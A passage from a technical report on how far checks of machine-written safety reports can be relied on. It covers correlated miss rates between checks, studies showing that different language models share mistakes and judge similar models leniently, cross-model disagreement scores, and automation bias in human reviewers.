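joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks of the same kind gives (mean of θ)². The expected rate at which both checks miss an error is higher than this by the variance of θ, so the two figures are equal only if all errors are equally hard to find.

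Suppose 90% of errors are easy, so a check misses each with a probability of 0.05, and 10% are hard, with a probability of 0.95. The mean of θ is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, and its variance is 0.0729. Two checks therefore miss 0.0196 + 0.0729 = 0.0925, or 9.25% of the errors, almost five times as many as the multiplication suggests:

| Number of checks | Easy errors missed | Hard errors missed | All errors missed | Prediction if independent |
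|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 90% | 9.25% | 1.96% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 86% | 8.6% | 0.27% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 60% | 6.0% | almost 0 |

Out of 1,000 errors, one check misses 140, and 95 of these are hard to catch. A second check misses 92.5 of the 140, or 66%. Nearly all the remaining errors are hard to catch, so a third check lowers the share of errors missed by every check only from 9.25% to 8.6%.

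The example also shows that one check can miss fewer errors than another when each is run once, but more when each is run twice. If a new prompt reduces the miss rate for easy errors from 5% to 1%, a single check misses 10.4% of all errors, and running it twice still misses 9.0%. If the prompt instead reduces the miss rate for hard errors from 95% to 70%, a single check misses 11.5%, but running it twice misses only 5.1%.

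The calculation assumes that the checks do not influence each other. A reviewer that reads an earlier reviewer's findings may adopt the same judgements, which can raise the joint miss rate even further.

Eckhardt and Lee studied systems that take a majority vote. In one of their invented examples, five programs would have been enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but seventeen were needed because some inputs were harder than others. Adding programs can make the vote less reliable on inputs where more than half of them are likely to fail. Suppose a model makes the same error about a claim in 60% of its generations and gets it right in the rest. A majority vote keeps the error 65% of the time with three generations and 83% of the time with 21. If a single check is enough to raise a flag, adding another cannot increase the chance that every check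 misses the error, although it will usually add false alarms.

### Combining different kinds of check

Two different checks may find different errors hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written with different methods. For two checks A and B, the result is

joint miss rate = (mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

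The covariance is positive if the errors that check A tends to miss are also the ones that check B tends to miss. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the two checks together miss fewer errors than independent checks would.

In this example, each check misses 14% of all errors. As before, 10% of errors are hard for A and 10% are hard for B, and only the overlap changes:

| Errors that are hard for A and B | Covariance | Joint miss rate |
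|---|---|---|
| All the same | +0.0729 | 9.25% |
| Half the same | +0.0324 | 5.2% |
| All different | −0.0081 | 1.15% |

A check that is weak on its own can therefore be a useful addition. Suppose check C misses 30% of errors, more than twice as many as A, but misses easy and hard errors equally often. A and C together miss 0.14 × 0.30, or 4.2%, less than half of what two checks of type A miss. For the pump-trip report, a small program that converts every time from UTC and compares it with the log would find only errors that involve times, but it could help more than another language model that misreads the time zone.

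Littlewood, Popov and colleagues consider a negative covariance unlikely for separately written programs but more plausible for methods of finding errors, because people can choose methods that target different kinds of error. A negative covariance is less plausible for two language models with similar prompts, since neither is aimed at the errors the other misses. Calculating the covariance requires a record of which errors each model found, and knowing that the models come from different developers is not enough.

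The same researchers also point out that finding many errors may not make a system much more reliable. Their model weights each fault by how often it causes a failure. For a safety-critical report, it makes sense to weight each error by the harm it could cause. Two checks that together miss only 2% of all errors could still leave the report unsafe if the missed errors include most of the wrong drug doses.

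### What Song's counts show

Song's experiment with planted errors allows a direct test of independence. In the first run, the fresh-session review by Claude Opus 4.6 and the review by GPT-5.4 had these results:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Opus 4.6 missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

If the misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86 / 150). They both missed 65, a joint miss rate of 43% instead of 36%. Song also compared the reviews within each text, and the two together still found fewer errors than independent reviews would have, so differences in difficulty between texts don't fully explain the result.

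The detection rates for the five types of planted error show part of the reason. These are averages over all valid runs, and GPT-5.4 also had the original request in this comparison:

| Type of error | Opus 4.6, fresh session | GPT-5.4 with request |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 58% |
| Contradiction | 37% | 53% |
| Misleading for a reader | 19% | 34% |
| Omission | 19% | 21% |
| Would fail in practice | 13% | 26% |

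Both models were best at finding wrong facts and contradictions. With these rates, the formula for two different checks gives a covariance of about 0.018, or roughly three extra joint misses among 150 errors. The first run had 11 more joint misses than expected if the checks were independent, so most of the excess probably comes from differences within each error type. For example, some wrong facts may be much harder to recognise than others.

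Gemini 2.5 Pro, the third reviewer, found 29% of the errors on average when it reviewed the texts without the original request. It found only two of the 65 errors that the other two models had both missed, but would have found about 19 if its misses had been independent of theirs.

The program that matched flags with planted errors could have caused some of this overlap. If the description of an error used unusual keywords, the program might have failed to recognise correct flags from all three models and recorded three misses. The size of this effect is unknown.

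### The effective number of checks

Statisticians have a formula for how much information several correlated measurements contain. If ρ is the correlation between any two of *n* measurements, their effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0 the measurements are independent and all *n* count in full. With ρ = 1 they count as one. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each score has the variance σ², the average of *n* correlated scores has the variance

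σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* independent scores has the variance σ² / m, and setting the two equal gives *m* = n_eff.

The formula works well when several models score a report and software averages the scores. If five models each rate a report's reliability from 0 to 100 and the correlation between their scoring errors is 0.5, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as averaging 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent scores would. Averaging scores from a hundred such models would still reduce it less than averaging two independent scores.

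It is less suitable for joint misses. The variance of an average depends only on how pairs of scores vary together, whereas the joint miss rate of three checks depends on how often all three miss the same error. Two sets of checks can therefore have the same correlation and very different joint miss rates. Set 1 below is the earlier example with easy and hard errors. In Set 2, each check misses about 21% of the errors with a probability of 0.66 and always finds the rest. In both sets, a single check misses 14% of errors and the correlation between the misses of two checks is 0.61:

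| Number of checks | Effective number | Joint miss rate, Set 1 | Joint miss rate, Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 9.25% | 9.25% |
| 3 | 1.36 | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 1.55 | 6.0% | 0.3% |

With ten checks, the joint miss rate is about 18 times higher in Set 1, although the effective number is the same. Set 1 contains errors that almost every check misses, whereas in Set 2 each check has a reasonable chance of finding any given error. Eckhardt and Lee similarly objected to an earlier model of software failures, doubting that a single correlation coefficient could describe how failures coincide across different inputs.

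For Opus and GPT-5.4 in Song's first run, the correlation between misses is about 0.31, so the two reviews are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. An operator can't use that figure to work out how many errors both models missed or what a third model could add. To find the joint miss rate of three checks, someone has to run all three on the same known errors and count the errors that all three missed.

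## How often different models make the same mistakes

Few reports come with a full list of their errors, so most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from exam questions, where researchers can score hundreds of models against one answer key.

### Measuring shared error

The most obvious measure, how often two models are right or wrong together, is high for accurate models even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 810 questions and both are wrong on 10, so their results match on 82% of questions. If they share half of their errors, both are wrong on 50 questions, five times as many, but the match rate rises only to 90%.

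"Error consistency", a measure from research on image recognition, removes the matches that chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

It is 0 if the two models' errors are independent, and (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44 if the models share half their errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match and ignores how sure the models are. Their own measure, CAPA, uses the probability p(o) that a model gives to each answer option *o*. The observed match is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

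c_obs = mean over all questions of Σ_o p_1(o) × p_2(o)

If q_1 and q_2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and a question has *m* options, the expected match is

c_exp = q_1 × q_2 + (1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × mean of 1 / (m − 1)

CAPA is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp). A positive value means the models match more often than independent models of the same accuracy would.

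Whether different wrong answers should count as a match depends on the check. Comparing versions of a report reveals errors that differ, so CAPA suits this check because it doesn't count different wrong answers as a match. A proofreading model either flags an error or misses it. With only two outcomes and no probabilities, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency.

### Hundreds of models compared

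Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Random choices among those options would match a third of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

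These percentages don't measure how often two models get the same question wrong. In the example with 1,000 questions, a rate of 60% means 6 identical wrong answers if the models' errors are independent, and 30 if half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting.

The researchers then estimated which pairs of models overlap most in their wrong answers. On HELM, the rate of identical wrong answers was 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face questions, the rate rose by 7 points for a shared company, 8 points for a shared base architecture, and 5 points for high accuracy. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so two of them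 may still miss fewer in total than two weaker models with less overlap.

Models with different brand names are not necessarily different models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no published connection between the two.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

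### Models as judges of similar models

If a checker shares the writer's mistakes, it should accept more of them. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges, all open models from 2024, and 39 answering models. Each model answered 8,707 exam questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar the models were. The judges then decided, without an answer key, whether each free-text answer was correct.

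Every judge accepted more answers from models that were similar to it. This is partly because good models resemble good judges, but the correlation between similarity and acceptance was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the team controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). The correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency.

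Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for scoring other models. This made weaker models' scores too high, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and stronger models' scores too low, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. The same thing may happen when a weaker model proofreads a stronger one, which fits the false alarms that Song attributed to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge.

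### Forecasts and confident answers

Models make similar mistakes in forecasting as well as on multiple-choice questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and argues that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one.

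The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome puts both off by the same amount in the same direction. So the correlation partly measures how unpredictable the events were. The models' common bias is clearer evidence of shared mistakes, since all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

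Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether answers that agree are more likely to be correct. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, in batches of 50 answers to the same question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and from a mathematics competition. The majority answer was right more often when more of the 50 answers agreed, but the link was weak (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, hardly better than GPT-4.1's 52% error rate on all the GPQA questions.

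Agreement between developers was not reliable either. On 46 GPQA questions, Ding compared the majority answers of GPT-4.1 with those of three Claude models:

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance rate accounts for each model's preference for certain answer letters, so those preferences don't explain the overlap. But the samples are tiny, and the result for Opus 4.7 is not statistically significant.

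### Panels that vote

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a task that resembles checking a claim against a source record. The models read two sentences and decided whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had the same error patterns but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. By the formula for the effective number of checks, the nine votes are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes.

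All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. On 22 of the 51, they gave different wrong answers, so comparing the answers would at least have shown that some were wrong. On the other 29, all nine gave the same wrong answer. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs, so 9% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli drew a third of the sample from the pairs on which people disagreed most.

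Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models, whose votes were still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. Choosing models carefully helped more than adding models. The researchers took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the replaced models had largely made the same errors as the others. But the researchers selected and scored these panels on the same items, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

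Newer models also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than Gemini alone (90.5%). If 15 independent models had the same average accuracy of 75%, most of them would be right on about 98% of the questions. The weak models on the panel could explain why the vote did worse than Gemini, but not why it fell so far below 98%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

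Panels of strong judges gain little in other tests too. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, and the best single judge 89.55%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives stronger support for mixing models, reporting an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 across families. Using a second model from the same family therefore lowered the correlation by 0.16, and using one from another family lowered it by only a further 0.05. But on two hard tests with equally strong frontier models, mixing models changed accuracy by only −0.8 to +3.6 points.

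Shared errors also affect how many votes a decision should need. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models. In that model, some errors remain however large the committee is, and the best threshold depends on how much the models' errors overlap and on the relative harm of false acceptance and false rejection. A simple majority may therefore be the wrong rule for flagging errors in a safety-critical report, where a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm.

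### When disagreement is informative

Shared errors weaken agreement as evidence far more than disagreement. In this invented example, two models each write the same 1,000 claims and get 50 of them wrong:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong in the same way | 0.5 | 20 |
| Both wrong in different ways | 2 | 5 |
| Only one model wrong | 95 | 50 |
| Disagreements in total | 97 | 55 |
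| First model wrong when they disagree | 51% | 55% |
| First model wrong when they agree | 0.06% | 2.1% |

In both columns, the first model is wrong in about half of the disagreements, so the operator has good reason to check them. Agreement is much less reassuring in the right-hand column, where the error rate among matching claims is nearly 40 times higher. The comparison also finds only 30 of the first model's 50 errors there, compared with nearly all of them in the left-hand column.

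Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure disagreement without having the second model write anything:

1. The writing model answers a question at temperature 0.
2. Software gives the question and the finished answer to a second model, the verifier.
3. The verifier reads the answer in one pass and computes the probability that it would have given to each token.
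4. The software combines these probabilities into a score. A high score marks the answer as suspect.

The main score is the cross-model perplexity. For an answer of *T* tokens to which the verifier gives the probabilities p_1 to p_T, it is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ_t log p_t)

Suppose the verifier has read the pump log and scores a three-token claim whose last token names the pump. If it gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the score is 1.1. If the claim names the wrong pump and the last probability is 0.02, the score is 4.1. The same error would barely change the score of a long report. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.9, lowering one probability to 0.02 raises the score only from 1.11 to 1.13, so the software would have to score each claim separately.

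A second score, cross-model entropy, measures the verifier's uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token the writing model chose. Gorbett and Jana compared both scores with "within-model entropy", the writing model's uncertainty about its own tokens, which cannot reveal errors that the writing model makes with high confidence. On MMLU exam questions, cross-model perplexity outperformed within-model entropy for 12 of 15 model pairs, with an average AUROC of 0.73 against 0.59.

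They also tried other ways of using the verifier. These are the average AUROC values for pairs whose accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points:

| Use of the verifier | Exam questions | Trivia with a source text | Trivia from memory | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking it whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
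| Comparing its own answer with the writer's | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Asking the verifier directly was barely better than guessing. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and gave only a yes or no, so the result is weak evidence about how well a large model that explains its flags would do. Having the verifier write its own answer worked best in every column, but it takes more computation. On the trivia questions with a source text, which are closest to a report, the verifier's uncertainty was more useful than its surprise at particular tokens.

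The method fails when the verifier and the writer lack the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5 7B checked trivia answers from Mistral 7B, a model about as accurate, the perplexity score had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85. The score can also rise for a correct answer that the verifier would have worded differently. The method also requires the verifier's probabilities for text it didn't write, which many commercial services don't provide.

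### Why models share mistakes

Spiro suggests that the overlap arises partly because developers train their models on much of the same public text, use similar architectures and train on human feedback in similar ways. The models may also have learned mistakes that people commonly make. Human forecasts made on Metaculus before ChatGPT appeared were biased on much the same topics as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87, but that figure is based on only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. None of these studies varied only the training data, so they can't separate the possible causes.

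A shared developer seems to explain only a small part of the overlap. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that models of similar ability resemble one another more than models from the same company do.

Flawed test questions can make the overlap look larger than it is. One Colombian question had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and others referred to a document that the models had not received. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer appear to make the same mistake. This matters more for accurate models. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, those questions can make up at most 5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 20% for a model that scores 90%. Flawed keys could account for some of the trend towards more similar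 mistakes among better models.

The evidence is mixed on whether models make the same mistakes because some questions are hard. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and this explained between 7% and 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models on the main dataset. Neither result contradicts Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which an input is hard if programs tend to fail on it, even if people find it easy. But an operator probably can't tell from how difficult a claim looks whether several models will all get it wrong.

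### From exam questions to reports

A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models can easily pick the same one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) argues that wrong answers in open-ended tasks can vary so widely that the correct answer gets the most votes even if fewer than half of the voters choose it. Invented details in a report may also vary this widely, since two models are unlikely to invent the same phone call at 01:50.

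Other claims in a report have only a few plausible answers. For example, the pump is A or B, the lesion is on the left or the right, and a time is in UTC or local time. The multiple-choice results may be a reasonable guide for these claims.

The exam studies also tested recall, but shared misreadings of the log are probably a greater concern for reports. The panels used by Kohli and by Li and colleagues are closer to this situation because the models were given the sentences they judged. The models' errors still overlapped strongly, although everyday sentences are more ambiguous than most log entries.

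Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a judgement more like rating the severity of an incident. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. However, the researchers measured each error as the difference from a human rating, so a human rater's mistake counted as an error shared by all the models.

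Manrique and colleagues also had the models answer 737 questions in free text. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the multiple-choice questions, but none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The 87% figure for identical wrong answers covers only the multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues also used only multiple-choice questions, because researchers still lack a reliable way to score the similarity of mistakes in free text.

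## Review by a human operator

The automatic checks work from the draft, the source record or both, so they do not catch errors in the record itself. The operator can catch these by inspecting the pump, asking the patient or phoning the officer who was at the scene. But experiments suggest that people who review machine-written text miss many errors they have the knowledge to find.

### Evidence from outside the record

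In the pump-trip report, the bearing temperature of 61 °C came from a loose sensor. A shift engineer may remember that this sensor has come loose before, or can measure the housing temperature with an infrared thermometer. The engineer also knows whether anyone phoned the contractor at 01:50.

An operator who reads the report at a desk with only the log has none of these advantages, and is no more likely than a model to flag 61 °C as abnormal. The review therefore needs evidence from outside the log for at least the claims people will act on. Here that means the bearing temperature, because the advice to restart the pump depends on it. A plant could require a manual measurement before every restart, so that the check doesn't depend on someone becoming suspicious.

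A case study from Idaho National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, gives examples of what experts notice. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool running GPT-4o to write one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, a document that describes a nuclear facility, its hazards and its safety systems. The facility was a real test building for reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat, and the team assumed it housed a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Nuclear safety analysts then commented on the chapter.

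The analysts objected that the chapter gave a reactor power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what the building can take. It also described emergency core cooling and control by boric acid, which belong to other types of reactor. People who know reactors can spot such errors without looking anything up. The analysts also noticed omissions, including most of the numerical design values.

Expertise may not be enough to catch another of the same tool's errors. In a separate test on one section, the tool gave the building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the limit in the design document is 5,500. A reader who doesn't remember the limit has no reason to doubt the larger number, and would have to look it up to notice the error. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the right value.

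The analysts estimated that starting from the draft would halve the time needed to produce the document. Nobody measured the saving, and Sinha Roy and colleagues do not report how many errors the analysts found or missed. The tool's function for checking the whole document was also not working. Many comments were about repetition, acronyms defined several times and leftover instructions to the model. Software could have caught these problems before the experts spent time on them.

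### How many errors reviewers miss

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in machine-written replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. Twenty primary-care doctors received 18 patient messages with a draft reply to each, and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

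Four drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors noticed. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each of these drafts without any edits, yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the tool's performance. All the doctors worked with drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have made similar mistakes in replies they wrote themselves.

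The doctors caught omissions about as often as they caught false statements, so they could be a useful complement to proofreading models, which seem to be much worse at omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) paired sound clinical notes with copies that contained one planted error, and had eight versions of a model-based check score both notes. The checks scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, and they call the comparison with the doctors only indicative because the tasks were different.

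The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound notes. An operator can do something similar by hand. Before opening the pump-trip report, the engineer could list the important log entries and then tick them off while reading, which would leave the valve alarm unticked.

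Two randomised trials tested doctors on diagnosis with optional advice from a model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked on six written cases in 75 minutes during the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Half received GPT-4o's normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

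The doctors offered faulty advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered only correct advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three cases had faulty advice, so the loss on those three would be about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the advice could be larger still. However, part of the difference may come from correct advice helping the comparison group, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice is worse than working alone.

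### Automation bias, rare errors and lack of time

Automation bias is one likely reason for these results. Researchers first described it in aviation, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of its size. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

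| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the best group was wrong more often than right. An organisation therefore can't solve the problem just by giving the review to senior staff. The effect may be smaller for reports, because an operator can look up a time in a log, whereas a rating on a scale is partly a matter of judgement.

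Errors were also much more common in these experiments than they should be in a working system. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' attention faded because most of the drafts were sound. If so, an operator who finds one error in 50 reports could be less attentive than a doctor who encounters four in 18. However, participants in a simulation know that no patient will suffer, so they may take less care than they would at work.

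Fluent writing is another plausible cause. An unsure human author may write a vague or clumsy sentence, which warns the reader, but a language model can describe an invented phone call as smoothly as a real one. The Cisco reviewers' praise for a largely machine-written report fits this explanation. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested the effect of fluent text.

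The three forensic reports that Das and colleagues checked contained 547 claims, or about 180 each. If an operator needs 20 seconds to look up a claim, checking one report takes about an hour. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more to a model when its output is harder to verify. An operator with ten minutes would do better to check the 30 most important claims than to skim all 180.

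A bad draft can also use up the time it was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care doctors. The researchers built a tool that compares machine-written replies with real ones. If managers count only the time saved on writing, they may leave too little for review.

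### How flags change reading

A flag should direct the operator's limited time to the passages that need checking, but it may also make the rest of the text look safe. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found this problem with software that places prompts on suspicious areas of mammograms. When the software did not mark a cancer, readers who saw its output were less likely to detect it than readers who worked without the software. The readers who saw the output seem to have taken the missing prompt as a sign that the film was normal.

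Whether flags help overall depends on how many errors the check finds. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the check and *a* the share of flagged errors that the operator corrects. Without flags, the operator finds a share u_0 of all errors. With flags, the operator reads the unflagged text less carefully and finds only a share u_1 of the errors in it. The total share of errors corrected is then

s × a + (1 − s) × u_1

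and flags are an improvement only if

s > (u_0 − u_1) / (a − u_1)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the operator finds 40% of errors without flags. With flags, the operator corrects 90% of the flagged errors but finds only 20% of the others. The check then has to flag more than 29% of all errors for the operator to catch more with it than without it. In Song's experiment, seven of the ten review versions found less than that. The real threshold could easily be higher or lower, but a weak check can clearly do harm even if all its flags are correct. False alarms raise the threshold further if they lead the operator to ignore flags.

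Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested flags on machine-written medical summaries. Their system marks unsupported sentences in the summary in red. For omissions, it marks sentences in the source in blue:

1. GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance, with 1 for essential, 0.5 for relevant and 0 for not relevant.
2. It also rates five times whether the summary covers the sentence, with 1 for covered, 0.5 for partly covered and 0 for omitted.
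3. The software averages the ratings and subtracts the coverage from 1, which gives a score for how much is missing.
4. It flags the sentence if both the importance and the missing share reach their thresholds.

Suppose the model rates the valve alarm in the pump log as essential four times and relevant once, and judges it omitted all five times. The alarm's importance is then 0.9 and its missing share is 1, so the software would flag it at thresholds of, say, 0.7 and 0.6. Bedi and colleagues set the real thresholds using documents with known errors. In their main tests, they aimed to leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged on average.

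Three clinicians who co-authored the paper then did a total of 75 reviews of summaries, with and without the flags. Without flags, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, they found 60.3% themselves, and the reviews took no longer. The figure rises to 79.0% if it includes omissions that the software flagged but the clinicians did not report. The smaller gain may be closer to the practical benefit, because an omission stays in the summary if the operator doesn't act on the flag.

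The number of flags also affects how much work the operator has to do. For short radiology reports, the software flagged about two source sentences per document as possible omissions. For summaries of hospital stays, it flagged 71 sentences, or 62% of the source, and for a set of discharge summaries, it flagged 236 sentences, or 66%. At those rates, checking the flags would save the operator little reading compared with going through the whole record. Raising the thresholds would shorten the list, but the software would then miss more omissions.

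A newer trial used flags to warn about whole answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, both calculated from the average verdict of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

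The traffic light is a form of cross-model review, but the doctors received the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the trial can't show whether the light itself helped. The three models may also make the same mistakes, and a green light on a wrong answer could then do the same harm as a missing prompt on a mammogram. For a safety-critical report, it seems safer to mark only suspected errors and remind the operator that unmarked text can still be wrong.

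The evidence on adding explanations is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiology diagnoses improved when the model's answers included its reasoning, because physicians could find and correct errors more easily. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A flag could avoid part of this problem by citing evidence instead of giving an argument for a conclusion. An operator can check "Pump B appears in the log at 01:42" in a few seconds without having to trust the model that wrote it.

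### Reading before or after the flags

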